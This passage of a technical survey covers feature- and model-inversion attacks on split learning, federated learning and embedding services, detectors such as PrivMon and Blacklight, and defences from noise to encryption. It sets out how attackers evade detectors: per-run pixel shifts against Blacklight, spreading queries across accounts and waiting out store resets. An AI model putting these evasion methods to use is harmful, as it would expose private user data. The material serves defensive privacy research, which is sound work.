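Here, s is the server's real layers, which stay fixed during this step, and ℓ is the classification error. The first term trains the simulator to produce features that s classifies correctly. The second rewards features that a discriminator D classifies as the client's. The server also trains a decoder to invert the simulator, and uses another discriminator to make the decoder's reconstructions of private images look realistic. Meanwhile, it carries out the agreed training and returns the correct gradients.

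SDAR worked even when the client held 15 of a network's 20 layers. On CIFAR10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, its mean squared error was 0.021, equivalent to a PSNR of about 17 dB. The best earlier passive attack had an error of 0.057. SDAR's images looked only slightly worse than those from hijacking. The discriminator for the simulator's features was essential, because without it the error rose to 0.058.

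The main tests favoured the attacker, since the auxiliary images came from the same collection as the private ones and there were just as many of them. But the error rose only to 0.030 when the attacker had one-twentieth as many auxiliary images as private ones, and it was 0.026 when the simulator had a different architecture. When the client kept the last layers and the labels, SDAR also inferred about 98% of the labels.

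FORA (feature-oriented reconstruction attack), introduced in *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, needs less information. The server doesn't use labels or know the client's architecture, and its auxiliary images come from a different collection. The server trains a substitute for the client's layers using a discriminator and a kernel distance, the type of measure VarDetect uses to recognise unusual queries. It then trains an inverse network on the substitute. The table gives the SSIM of the reconstructions at four split points, from shallowest to deepest.

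| Private images | Auxiliary images | Split 1 | Split 2 | Split 3 | Split 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR10 photographs | 5,000 from CINIC-10 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| CelebA faces | 10,000 from FFHQ | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

FORA works well at shallow splits but fails at the deepest one on CIFAR10. Its results on faces depend heavily on which auxiliary images are used. At the second split, SSIM rose from 0.48 to 0.78 when the auxiliary images came from the same collection as the private faces. A deep split and unusual private data may therefore offer some protection against FORA, although SDAR's results show that a deep split alone isn't always enough.

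Neither attack changes the gradients, so the earlier proof about passive attackers applies. No client-side detector can do better than guessing. In the comparison on CIFAR10, Gradients Scrutinizer halted the hijacking attack, while the images FORA reconstructed were almost as good as those from hijacking with no detector. A passive attack also leaves the client with a properly trained model, whereas a client whose model has been hijacked might eventually notice that the model performs badly.

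Passive attacks may be easier when the client fine-tunes a language model, because the client usually starts from a public model. Liu and colleagues describe an attack, BiSR, that relies on the client's weights staying close to the public ones during fine-tuning. The server can then use the public weights to train an inverse network, instead of building a substitute model from scratch. BiSR also matches gradients to recover tokens, using the features and gradients that the client and server already exchange.

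By 2026, researchers were treating passive reconstruction as the main practical threat. Liu and colleagues compare 12 inversion attacks, nine of them passive, and note that hijacking can be detected, while passive attacks can evade detectors that look for abnormal gradients. Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues (2026) designed their defence, *LightSplit*, to reduce what the features reveal to a server that follows the protocol, and they single out SDAR as a critical risk.

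### Why federated learning is different

Detection looks more promising for clients in federated learning, where each client trains a copy of the whole model and sends its weight changes to a server. The server combines the changes from many clients and sends back an updated model. A dishonest server can alter the model so that a client's changes reveal more about its data. This is gradient inversion, so the results don't directly apply to feature inversion, but the client must also decide whether to trust what the server sends.

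*Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) reviews these attacks and concludes that, under realistic conditions, they can't be both highly effective and hard to detect. Some attacks insert an extra layer at the start of the model, but the client's software will normally reject or ignore an unexpected layer. Others rewrite existing layers to pass the input through almost unchanged, which a client can discover by inspecting the weights.

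A client can also check whether one example dominates the gradient for a batch. A published test divides the length of the largest single-example gradient by the sum of the others' lengths in each layer, and reports the highest ratio. Four equal lengths give a ratio of one third, while lengths of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 3, well above the usual threshold of 1. Wang and Li found that this test misses some attacks that are obvious from the weights, so a client needs to check the weights as well.

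SEER is the hardest attack to detect. It produces its altered weights through ordinary training, which leaves no obvious pattern, and it can extract an image from a batch of 512. However, it depends on batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages over the whole batch, and on the client taking only one training step before replying. Wang and Li found that other kinds of normalisation, or several local steps, greatly weaken the attack. They also propose a detector that examines the statistics of the model's weights before the client trains it.

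A split-learning client has to send features before it receives any gradients, whereas a federated client can inspect the whole model before it computes anything from private data. Even if SplitOut flags the server after 10 batches of 64 images, the server already has the features of 640 private images.

A server also has more reason to cheat in federated learning than in split learning. In federated learning, a client's update usually mixes many examples and training steps, so an honest server has difficulty recovering any single example. A server that wants to recover more has to alter the model, and the client may notice. In split learning, the normal protocol already gives the server separate features for every example.

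## How much computation does a more sensitive detector cost?

A detector that compares queries can often become more sensitive with little extra computation. The main drawback is that settings that catch more attack queries also tend to flag more ordinary ones. The detectors in this section target model inversion, membership inference or adversarial examples. Their speed and memory use should be similar against feature inversion, but their accuracy may be very different. Detectors that compare activations or gradients have other computing requirements, such as the large covariance matrices used for a Fréchet distance or the training that the client must do for SplitOut.

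### Delay and throughput

Delay is the time a detector adds to each reply, and throughput is the number of queries it can process in a day. A second server doubles the throughput but doesn't shorten the delay for any one query.

Too little throughput can still cause long delays. A service with a million queries a day receives about 11.6 a second. A detector that handles 6.3 a second falls behind by about 5 queries every second, so after an hour it has a backlog of about 19,000. If it has to approve each query before the model answers, someone who sends a query at that point will wait 50 minutes.

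### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose an attacker sends 50,000 queries over 30 days to the same service, or about 1,667 a day. The detector has a true positive rate of 0.7, so it catches about 1,167 of them each day. The number of false alarms depends on the other 998,333 queries that day.

| False positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are correct |
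| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1,167 | 9,983 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 1,167 | 998 | 54% |
| 0.0001 | 1,167 | 100 | 92% |

A more sensitive setting can make the alarms less useful. Raising the true positive rate from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 333 true alarms a day. If the same change doubles the false positive rate from 0.001 to 0.002, it also adds 998 false alarms a day, and the share of alarms that are correct falls from 54% to 43%.

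The burden of a false alarm depends on the response. If a person spends five minutes on each, 998 false alarms a day take 83 hours of work. Rejecting a single query is far less of a burden, and an honest user can try again. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020), a detector of adversarial examples, rejects queries rather than closing accounts, partly because attackers can easily open new accounts.

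Counting alarms by account can remove most of the false ones. Suppose 100,000 people each send ten queries a day, and false alarms occur at random at a rate of 0.001 per query. The chance that a given person triggers three or more in a day is about one in 8 million. An alert that requires three alarms from one account in a day would then go off by mistake about once every 80 days, while an attacker who used a single account would trigger it almost at once. But false alarms aren't random, and a single doorbell camera could trigger hundreds. An attacker could also spread queries across accounts, and with 1,700 of them would need to send only about one query a day from each.

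### Three ways to search earlier queries

A stateful detector has to find the earlier queries that most resemble the new one. The simplest method compares the new query with every earlier one. Li and colleagues found that comparing one ImageNet photograph with a million others took 23 minutes on a six-core server. At a million queries a day, a service would need about 16,000 such servers, plus 150 GB to store the pictures.

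PrivMon compares 2,048-bit codes instead of pictures, and each code takes up only 256 bytes. In theory, hashing also makes the search time grow much more slowly than the number of stored queries, n. Ko and colleagues give the growth as n^ρ · log n, where the exponent is

ρ = log(1/p₁) / log(1/p₂)

Here p₁ is the chance that two similar pictures get the same bit, and p₂ is the chance that two dissimilar ones do. The paper omits the logarithms from the fraction, but the standard formula includes them. For vectors 10 and 60 degrees apart, p₁ is 0.94 and p₂ is 0.67, so ρ is about 0.14. Storing a million queries instead of 5,000 would multiply the search time by about 3.4, compared with 200 for an exact search.

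Blacklight uses a different kind of hash:

1. Round every pixel value to a coarse scale, so that tiny changes disappear.
2. Lay the values out in one long row and take every run of 50 neighbouring values, or 20 for small colour pictures.
3. Turn each run into a large number with a one-way hash function and a secret random value.
4. Sort these numbers and keep the top 50 as the picture's fingerprint.
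5. Flag the query if it shares more than 25 of them with any single earlier query.

Sorting the hashes gives similar pictures similar fingerprints. Suppose a picture has only five runs, with hashes 90, 68, 47, 35 and 12, and the detector keeps the top two, 90 and 68, as the fingerprint. A small change to the picture might replace 35 with 21 without changing the fingerprint. If the change replaces 90 with 15 instead, the new fingerprint is 68 and 47, half of which still matches the old one.

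Blacklight finds matches by looking up each of the 50 numbers in a table that lists the earlier queries containing it. The number of lookups doesn't depend on how many queries the table covers, and in Li and colleagues' tests the search time hardly changed as the table grew. Checking a query against 100,000 others took a few milliseconds.

| | Exact search | PrivMon's codes | Blacklight's fingerprints |
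| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored for each query | 150 KB for a 224 × 224 picture | 256 bytes | 1,600 bytes |
| Search time as the store grows | Rises in proportion | Rises slowly, in theory | Hardly changes |
| What counts as a match | Any distance the defender chooses | Similar content | Long runs of unchanged pixels |

A slow search can make a detector less sensitive. The 2019 stateful detector compares each query with every stored query, so it empties its store after every alarm to keep the search short. When Li and colleagues tested it against five attacks on small photographs, it detected less than 2% of the attack queries, while Blacklight detected 69% to 99.6%. Attackers who continued after each alarm succeeded 78% to 100% of the time against the 2019 detector and never against Blacklight.

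But a fast approximation can miss matches that an exact search would find. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, evaded Blacklight by shifting one randomly chosen pixel value by one rounding step in each block the length of a run. The picture looks much the same, but almost every run's hash changes. An exact comparison of pixels would still have found the two versions close.

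Blacklight also saves memory by erasing its store once a day, which lets a patient attacker stop at the first rejection and continue after the next reset. The fastest attack that Li and colleagues tested needed an average of 1,092 resets, or about three years. If the defender erased the store every hour instead, the same number of resets would take 45 days.

### PrivMon's running costs

Ko and colleagues measured PrivMon and Blacklight on a server with one graphics card, using 10,000 queries for each test. PrivMon's window held 5,000 queries.

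| Pictures | PrivMon's memory | PrivMon's processor use | PrivMon's queries a day | Blacklight's queries a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small photographs (32 × 32 pixels) | 2.6–2.7 GB | 24–29% | 2.2–2.7 million | 2.5 million |
| Traffic signs (64 × 64) | 2.4–2.6 GB | 16% | 542,000–554,000 | 2.4 million |
| Faces (64 × 64) | 2.6 GB | 16% | 546,000 | 2.4 million |

PrivMon used at most 3 GB of memory and 29% of the processor, which is modest for a server. Throughput is the tighter limit, because PrivMon processes only 546,000 face pictures a day, or 6.3 a second. A service that receives a million a day would need two servers. The test pictures were also far smaller than phone photos, although a service could shrink its users' photos before checking them.

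Ko and colleagues describe PrivMon as faster than Blacklight because it processed 1.2 million queries in 11 hours, while Blacklight took nearly 14. PrivMon's speed in that test matches its speed on 32 × 32 pictures. On faces, Blacklight was more than four times as fast as PrivMon, but its AUC against model inversion was close to chance, so its speed would be of little use against that attack.

### Longer windows

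A stateful detector can find two similar queries only if both are in its window. Ko and colleagues worked out how many attack queries must share a window if the attacker has a deadline. Suppose an attack needs M queries within T days, and the service receives Q queries a day. The attacker's best plan is to space them evenly, with one attack query in every QT/M. Some window of w queries must then contain at least

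⌈ w / ⌈QT/M⌉ ⌉

attack queries, where the brackets mean rounding up. For w = 5,000, Q = 1 million, T = 30 and M = 50,000, there is one attack query in every 600, and 5,000/600 rounds up to 9. PrivMon can raise an alarm after two similar queries, so the attacker would have to slow down to one per window, which takes 250 days. Ko and colleagues consider that highly impractical.

A busier service gives the attacker more cover, because other people's queries push the attacker's out of the window sooner.

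| Queries a day | Window | Attack queries that must share a window | Days needed to send one per window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 5,000 | 9 | 250 |
| 10 million | 5,000 | 1 | 25 |
| 10 million | 50,000 | 9 | 250 |

If traffic grows tenfold and the window stays the same size, the attacker can finish within the 30 days without any two of their queries being in the window at once. The window has to grow in proportion to the traffic to restore the original protection.

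A longer window takes almost no extra computation. When Ko and colleagues increased it from 5,000 to 105,000 queries in one test, PrivMon's memory use stayed at 2.53 GB and its throughput at about 2.6 million small pictures a day. The constant memory use is plausible because even 105,000 codes occupy only 27 MB. The neural network and the rest of the software presumably use most of the memory.

The bound counts all of the attacker's queries, similar or not, so it does not protect against the attacker described earlier who works on thousands of pictures at once. In four membership-inference tests with shifted or rotated copies of pictures, PrivMon missed 90% to 98% of that attacker's queries with a window of 5,000, and 9% to 30% with a window of 100,000.

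The longer window also raised the false positive rate in most of these four tests, and in one it reached 9.8%. In the test with shifted pictures from ten categories, the share of missed attack queries fell from 98% to 30%, but the false positive rate rose from 2.3% to 5%. At a million queries a day, that increase means about 27,000 more false alarms daily. PrivMon's true positive rate with the longer window is 0.7, the same as in the base-rate example, but with a false positive rate of 5%, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

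### A formal trade-off

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives limits on how many attack queries such a detector can catch at a given false positive rate. In the paper's simpler model, the detector rounds every number in a query to the nearest whole number and raises an alarm if the result is identical to that of an earlier query. The attacker adds random noise with standard deviation β to a natural picture.

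If each query is a single number, the limit is

detection rate ≤ 1 − P(noise moves the number by more than 0.5) × (1 − α)

where α is the false positive rate. For β = 0.5, the noise exceeds 0.5 in 31.7% of cases. With a false positive rate of 1%, the detector can therefore catch at most 68.6% of the attack queries, and allowing 10% raises the limit only to 71.4%. If the attacker doubles the noise, the limit at 1% falls to 38.9%. The attacker's choice of noise matters much more here than the defender's tolerance for false alarms.

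For pictures with many numbers, Hooda and colleagues base their limit on the chance that the noise moves every number by more than 0.5. But changing a single number is enough to prevent an exact match, so the true limit is lower than theirs. With ten numbers, β = 0.5 and a false positive rate of 1%, the true limit is about 3%. This is a good reason for a detector to accept partial matches, as Blacklight does by requiring just over half of a fingerprint to match.

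Their general result covers detectors that raise an alarm when two queries' features are closer than a threshold. The detection rate can't exceed the chance that the attacker's random noise, as a step through the space of pictures, is shorter than

(K_U / K_L) × M / (1 − α)

M is the average distance between natural pictures. The feature extractor is the function that turns a picture into features, and K_L and K_U are the smallest and largest factors by which it stretches distances. The limit rises if the defender accepts more false positives or if natural pictures are further apart, and it falls if the attacker takes longer steps.

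This limit is often too high to be informative. Li and colleagues found that consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary photographs. For steps that short, the limit on the detection rate is almost 100%. The limit also rises with K_U / K_L, and Hooda and colleagues suggest that a larger ratio for PIHA, another detector of adversarial examples, is consistent with its better results on ImageNet. But a higher limit doesn't guarantee better performance.

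Their experiments are more useful as a guide to practice. They varied the thresholds of Blacklight and PIHA on two large image collections, and catching more attack queries always produced more false positives. Longer steps between queries made this trade-off worse for the defender, but they also made the attacker's gradient estimates poorer, so evading detection this way slows the attack. Longer steps don't slow an attacker who only collects training pairs for an inverse network.

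In the general result, α is the chance that two particular natural pictures look too similar, while a real detector compares each query with everything in its window. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that an ordinary query triggers at least one false match among n earlier ones is

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

With α at one in a million, the formula gives 0.5% for a window of 5,000, 9.5% for 100,000 and 63% for a million. When PrivMon's window grew in one test, its false positive rate rose only from 2.3% to 5%, while the formula would predict about 37%. The rise was probably smaller because the comparisons aren't independent, and a few unremarkable pictures account for most of the false matches.

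### Inspecting only some queries

A defender short of computing power could inspect only a random sample of the traffic. This weakens a stateful detector more than proportionally, because the detector has to inspect both queries in a similar pair to detect the similarity. If it inspects each query with probability s, it inspects both queries in a given pair with probability s². Inspecting half the queries therefore covers a quarter of the pairs, and inspecting a tenth covers 1%.

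Long attacks can still be obvious despite this loss. BREP-MI, the model-inversion attack used to test PrivMon, sends about 57,000 queries per person, so a 10% sample still contains about 5,700 of them. A short run of vec2text, which recovers text from an embedding, might send only six versions of a text. A 10% sample has an 11% chance of including at least two of them.

Sampling does help against slow attackers if the detector stores only the queries it inspects, because the window then covers more traffic. At a 10% sampling rate, a window of 5,000 stored queries covers 50,000 queries of traffic. Sampling reduces attack and ordinary traffic by the same proportion, so the window bound in the example above is still 9.

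Sampling accounts is usually better than sampling queries. A detector that inspects every query from a random 10% of accounts keeps 10% of the query pairs that come from a single account, while one that inspects a random 10% of all queries keeps only about 1% of them. The sampled accounts should change regularly, because an attacker outside a fixed sample would never be inspected.

### Blocking immediately or checking later

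A detector that runs before the model answers can refuse a query, but it delays every user and must handle peak traffic. If the defender checks the logs afterwards instead, the attacker already has the answers, but users face no added delay. The defender can also run the check at night and compare each query with later ones as well as earlier ones.

Checking later matters more when the attack is fast. If an attacker spreads BREP-MI's 57,000 queries over 30 days, an hourly check lets through about 80 before someone can close the account. Recovering a short text with ZSInvert takes about 90 seconds, so an hourly check would usually find the attack only after it had finished. Checking later also doesn't make the slowest detection methods practical, since an exact search through a million full-sized pictures would still need about 16,000 servers.

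A service can also combine the two by answering ordinary queries immediately and holding back only those that look suspicious. This requires a first check fast enough to run on every query.

### A cheap filter and a costly check

Suppose a first check takes 2 milliseconds, catches 95% of attack queries and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. A second check takes 200 milliseconds, confirms 90% of the attack queries it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the ordinary ones. Running the first check on every query and the second only on flagged queries takes about 12 milliseconds per query on average, compared with 200 if the second check ran on everything.

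If the two checks make independent mistakes, the combined true positive rate is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 and the false positive rate is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. In the base-rate example, 74% of alarms would then be correct. The first check should flag queries readily, because the second can't catch an attack query that the first misses. The second should also use different evidence, because if both look for similar pictures, the same doorbell camera will trigger both.

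The detector in *Query Provenance Analysis* first adds up the similarities in each group of linked queries. Two nearly identical holiday photographs might have a similarity of 0.9, so their group scores 0.9. An attacker who keeps each step at a similarity of 0.4, too low for Blacklight to detect, still produces a group that scores 11.6 after 30 queries. A simple statistical test picks out groups with unusually high scores. A small neural network then examines the shape of each group, because attack queries tend to spread out around one point, then move to another and spread out again.

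The second check makes a large difference. Without it, *Query Provenance Analysis* reports an average false positive rate of 5.29% across four image collections, compared with about zero when both checks run. In the main tests, with attackers sending 1% of the queries, the full method performed better than the two older detectors on average:

| | Blacklight | PIHA | Query provenance analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
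| Attack queries flagged | 71% | 77% | 96% |
| Alarms that were correct | 77% | 81% | 98% |
| False positive rate | 0.77% | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| Queries before the first alarm | 5 | 5 | 20 |

At the lower attack rate in the base-rate example, about 80% of the detector's alarms would be correct. On repetitive traffic, such as frames from face videos, it wrongly flagged 0.23% of queries, compared with 32% for Blacklight and 24% for PIHA.

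Even with its added analysis, the more sensitive detector took 1.9 to 14.5 milliseconds per query on a 128-core server, while Blacklight took 3 to 11 times as long. The speed comes largely from keeping only the 20 most suspicious groups in memory and moving the rest to disk, which nearly quadrupled throughput. Its main drawback is a longer wait for the first alarm.

Lee and colleagues' detector also begins with a lenient search for similar queries, but its second check uses the model's answers. A classifier usually gives each picture a probability for every category, and these probabilities are called soft labels. When a fixed camera films a car park, the probability of "car" moves up and down from frame to frame without much pattern. An attacker who gradually alters a picture of a car to make the model mislabel it chooses each query based on the last answer, so the probability tends to drift.

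The detector waits until it has at least 15 similar queries, then applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard check for whether values in a series depend on earlier ones. With n values and only neighbouring ones compared, the test computes

n(n + 2) r² / (n − 1)

where r is the correlation between each value and the next. With 15 values, a correlation of 0.2 gives 0.7 and a correlation of 0.7 gives 8.9. The detector's threshold corresponds to about 5.0 in this simple case, so it would flag only the second series. The full test also compares values that are further apart.

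In tests with five attacks, the method detected an average of 100% of the attack queries. Lee and colleagues report a false positive rate of zero for small photographs and 0.06 for ImageNet, compared with 0.31 and 0.42 for Blacklight. However, they define this rate in one place as the share of benign queries that are flagged, and in another as the share of flagged queries that are benign. Under the first definition, the ImageNet rate would mean 60,000 false alarms per million benign queries. Under the second, it would mean that 94% of the alarms in the test were correct, though that share would fall if attacks were rarer.

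In another experiment, Lee and colleagues ran the detector on 100 series of 50 queries for each of four types of traffic: attacks, unrelated pictures, noisy copies of one picture, and successive camera frames. On both image collections, the detector flagged all 100 attacks and none of the 300 harmless series, while Blacklight flagged nearly all the camera series. Footage filmed through dusk might be harder for the detector, because the probability of "car" could fall steadily as the light fades.

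The method needs little computation or memory. It processed about 30,000 queries in 1 minute for small photographs and 2.5 minutes for ImageNet, or 2 to 5 milliseconds per query, with less than 30 MB of memory and no graphics card. It detected attacks after an average of 20 queries on small photographs and 45 on ImageNet.

An attacker can overload the slow second check by sending many harmless queries that resemble one another. In the example with a 200-millisecond check, 100,000 near-copies would occupy one processor for more than five hours. The service would have to limit how many checks each account can trigger, or accept delays for everyone else.

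A company that sells text embeddings could reuse the structure of these detectors, but not Lee and colleagues' second check, because that check analyses category probabilities and an embedding service returns none. The company could test whether an account's successive embeddings drift steadily in one direction, though writers revising their drafts could again cause false alarms.

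## What protects features when detection cannot work?

A passive attacker leaves no trace, so any protection has to be in place before the features leave the device. A system can alter the features so that they carry less information about the input, divide them among several servers, or encrypt them. The first two methods can take as little computation as monitoring, but the evidence for them comes from tests against particular attacks, and newer attacks have defeated several of these defenses. The protection from encryption doesn't depend on how good inversion attacks are, but processing an encrypted input still takes seconds for a tiny picture and minutes for a short text.

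### Adding noise

The simplest change is to add a random number to each entry of an embedding. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), a study that repeats the vec2text experiments, gives the formula as

released embedding = φ(x) + λε

where φ(x) is the encoder's output for the text x, ε is a list of random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and λ sets the amount of noise.

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) report in *Denoising-Aware Inversion* that adding noise with λ set to 0.01 severely weakens vec2text but barely affects uses such as search. The attack subtracts the embedding of its guess from the target embedding, and both contain noise, so the difference is noisier than either one. In a 768-dimensional embedding, the noise shifts the target by about 0.28 and the difference by about 0.39. As the guess improves, the real difference shrinks and the noise hides more of it.

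An attacker who knows about the noise can remove some of it. Suppose an embedding is a single number, the noise has a variance of 1, and the released values have an average square of 5. The original values must then have an average square of 4. Multiplying each released value by 4/5 reduces the mean squared error from the originals from 1 to 0.8, even though the attacker has never seen an original value.

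Wang and colleagues' attack, DAEI, trains a network to remove noise from whole embeddings on the same principle, then runs vec2text on the results. On noisy embeddings, its BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences two texts share, was about 154% higher than vec2text's. The attacker needs to know the amount of noise, but can estimate it to within about 1% by embedding one text ten times. DAEI may still recover less from noisy embeddings than vec2text does from noiseless ones, but the earlier tests overstated the protection because their attacker didn't try to remove the noise.

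More noise also reduces accuracy. In *From Split to Share*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested Shredder, a 2020 defence that learns which noise does the least harm to a classifier. On small photographs, accuracy fell from 96.8% to 92.4%, while the structural similarity (SSIM) of a diffusion attack's reconstructions to the originals fell only from 0.95 to 0.78.

### Training features to reveal less

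Another approach is to train the device's layers so that their features depend less on the exact input. NoPeek penalizes statistical dependence between the features and the input, and DISCO learns to remove the groups of activations that reveal private information. Both add little computation after training.

Ren and colleagues tested noise combined with NoPeek on an early layer of ResNet-50. A classifier recognised none of the images that Mahendran and Vedaldi's older search reconstructed, but 62.2% of those FIA-Flow reconstructed. The vision-language model matched the main object in 55.0% of FIA-Flow's images, compared with 70.1% without a defence. If tested against only the older attack, the defence would have seemed to give nearly complete protection. Qiu and colleagues tested their progressive GAN attack against NoPeek, DISCO and a third defence. It outperformed an earlier attack against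 all three, though they report results only for the shallowest split.

Newer defences don't always get harder tests. *DiffusedSplitFed* (2026) uses a diffusion model to obscure the features of medical images during shared training. The attackers in its evaluation trained only on features from the first round, so an attacker who combined features from several rounds might do better.

### Eguard

Eguard protects text embeddings by passing each one through an extra network before anyone stores it. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Eguard*, train this network to reduce the mutual information between the text x and the protected embedding ê:

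I(x, ê) = H(x) − H(x | ê)

H(x) is the uncertainty about the text before seeing the embedding, and H(x | ê) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If a text is one of eight equally likely messages, the uncertainty is 3 bits. An embedding that narrows the choice to two messages leaves 1 bit, so the mutual information is 3 − 1 = 2 bits.

Nobody can compute this quantity directly for ordinary text, so another network estimates it during training. The estimate is a lower bound, so the embedding may leak more than estimated. Training also rewards good performance on a task such as search and keeps keywords apart from their antonyms, so that the embeddings remain useful.

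The tests covered sentiment analysis, logical inference, question retrieval and summarisation. The main attacker was GPT-2, trained to turn embeddings back into text. These are the results for sentiment analysis with the T5 encoder:

| Defence | Token F1 of the attack | Task accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| DP-Forward (noise) | 9.4% | 60.7% |
| Eguard | 4.8% | 93.8% |

According to the paper's headline figures, Eguard protects over 95% of tokens and keeps over 98% of task performance. The performance figure is slightly overstated, since T5's summarisation score fell by about 3%.

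The attack scores are so low that they raise a question about the test, because a decoder that ignored the embedding and wrote only common words such as "the" and "a" might do about as well. Scores this low would be surprising for a decoder trained on protected embeddings, but Liu and colleagues say only that they trained theirs on similar texts. They describe Eguard as robust to adaptive attacks, and decoders based on larger language models also scored about 4%, but a larger decoder is at the same disadvantage if it was trained on unprotected embeddings.

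The conference paper also doesn't test vec2text or ZSInvert, which check their guesses against the encoder. Elaasar and Lopes showed that vec2text works on text-embedding-3-small, one of the encoders that Eguard is meant to protect. If protected embeddings still work for search, an attacker who can query the protected encoder could look for texts whose embeddings match a stolen vector. Eguard's low scores are therefore weak evidence that it stops current attacks.

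The extra network has 24 layers, and every text has to pass through it. In training, it made each batch take 1.6 to 3.4 times as long, adding 7 to 21 milliseconds. It also performed worse with an encoder it wasn't trained on, so an owner would probably need to train a version for each encoder.

### LightSplit

LightSplit protects split learning by sending fewer numbers. The client multiplies its features by a fixed random matrix, which the server also knows. Suppose the features are (7, 4) and the client sends only 0.6 · 7 + 0.8 · 4 = 7.4. The features (3, 7) would also give 7.4, so the server can't tell which pair the client had. During training, a second technique called within-class compaction pulls the features of pictures with the same label towards their average. In the ideal case, the server would learn only what a typical cat looks like from the features of a particular cat picture.

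Cihangiroglu and colleagues tested three passive attacks and gave the attacker the matrix. SDAR also trains its own networks on whatever the client sends, so it adapts to the defence. On small photographs, the SSIM of SDAR's reconstructions fell from 0.83 to 0.52 when the client sent one-eighth as many numbers, and to about 0.35 with one-thirty-second. Adding compaction at the one-eighth setting lowered SSIM to 0.37 at moderate strength, but SSIM was 0.53 at ten times that strength. FORA's reconstructions also became less like the originals.

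The third attack, UnSplit, returned black images with identical error scores for every compression setting and random matrix. It may have stopped working, in which case these results give little information about what the features leak.

All three attacks date from 2024 or earlier, and none uses a modern diffusion model. This matters because an attacker with a good prior can choose between (7, 4) and (3, 7) if one is much more plausible. The researchers cite a proof that far fewer measurements than usual can be enough to recover a signal that a generative model could produce. They offer no formal guarantee and exclude attacks on a finished model whose layers no longer change.

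LightSplit cut the traffic of one training run from 152.6 GB to 4.8 GB. Accuracy fell by 3% to 6% of its original value with 10 categories of photograph and by 5% to 14% with 100. When each client had its own first layers, strong compaction could reduce accuracy by nearly half or more.

### Dividing features among servers

PrivDFS, the system in *From Split to Share*, sends each server only part of the features. The device runs one small layer, blurs and mixes its output, adds noise, and cuts the result into patches that it spreads over three shares. Each of three servers processes one share, and the device combines their answers. A classifier given a single share was right about 10% of the time on ten categories, no better than guessing.

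Liu and colleagues tested the defence against a modern attack adapted to it, using diffusion models trained to reconstruct pictures from these shares. When the attacker trained on images from a different collection, the defence lowered SSIM from 0.95 to 0.43 on small photographs and from 0.84 to 0.13 on faces. An attacker with images from the same collection reached 0.47 on the photographs. Training the system against such an attacker reduced this to 0.27 with almost no further loss of accuracy.

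Accuracy on the photographs was 92.5%, compared with 96.8% for ordinary split inference, a loss that the paper's summary does not mention. The device does about one-seventieth of the computation it would need for similar privacy with a deep split, but the service has to run three server models for every query. The protection also depends on the servers not sharing what they receive, which a customer who rents all three from one company cannot check.

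### Computing on encrypted data

Secure multiparty computation also divides data among servers, but each share on its own is random. To hide the number 7 in arithmetic that wraps around at 16, the client can send a random number, say 12, to one server and 11 to the other, since 12 + 11 = 23, which wraps to 7. To double the secret, each server doubles its own share, giving 8 and 6, which add up to 14. Neither server learns anything about the 7, however good its inversion attack.

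Multiplying by known weights is therefore easy, but the nonlinear functions between layers require comparisons that neither server can make alone. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) speeds up this part for language models. It runs 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as Sigma, the previous leader, with the same accuracy. It needs new random keys for every inference, and it assumes that both servers follow the protocol and that at most one tries to learn private data from what it receives.

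Homomorphic encryption needs only one server, which computes directly on encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted answer. Each operation adds noise to the encrypted numbers, so the server must regularly refresh them through a slow step called bootstrapping. *End-to-End NTT on FPGA for FHE Acceleration* (2026) reports 28 bootstrapping steps per picture for VGG16, an older image classifier, and 128 for ResNet-18 on larger pictures.

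Zhang and colleagues cite a 37-second delay for VGG16 under multiparty computation over a long-distance network, but that figure is for a system published in 2020. Specialized hardware has since made homomorphic encryption much faster. In *NPUFHE* (2026), classifying one 32 × 32 image with ResNet-20 takes 811 seconds on a processor core and 9.9 seconds on an AI accelerator. Accuracy falls only from 92.4% to 92.2%.

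Processing many inputs together lowers the average time per input but not the wait for a result. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) reports 8.9 seconds per picture in batches of 512, which implies well over an hour for the whole batch. *MOAI* (2026) reports an average of 2.4 minutes per text of up to 128 tokens, using the language model BERT on a graphics card. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of encrypted computation and cuts the delay to between about one-tenth and three-quarters of the delay in earlier combined systems.

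Monitoring needs far less hardware. Processing a million tiny pictures a day at 9.9 seconds each would take about 114 accelerators, and processing a million short texts a day at MOAI's speed would take about 1,600 graphics cards. PrivMon could check a million small face pictures a day with two servers, but monitoring doesn't protect against a passive server.

Encryption also makes monitoring harder, because a server can't easily compare queries it can't read. A dishonest user still receives the answers and could use them to run a model-inversion attack, while the service might see only how many queries were sent.

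### Removing the signal that probing needs

*Robust Privacy* addresses attackers who learn from the model's outputs. If the model gives nearby faces the same name, an attacker using BREP-MI cannot tell which way to adjust a candidate face.

The service adds random noise to N copies of each query, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The label is then guaranteed, with high confidence, to stay the same for any input within a distance

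R = (σ / 2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

Here σ is the amount of noise, p₁ is a lower limit on the chance that a noisy copy gets the top label, and p₂ is an upper limit on that chance for any other label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.05, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is 0.05 × 1.28 = 0.064.

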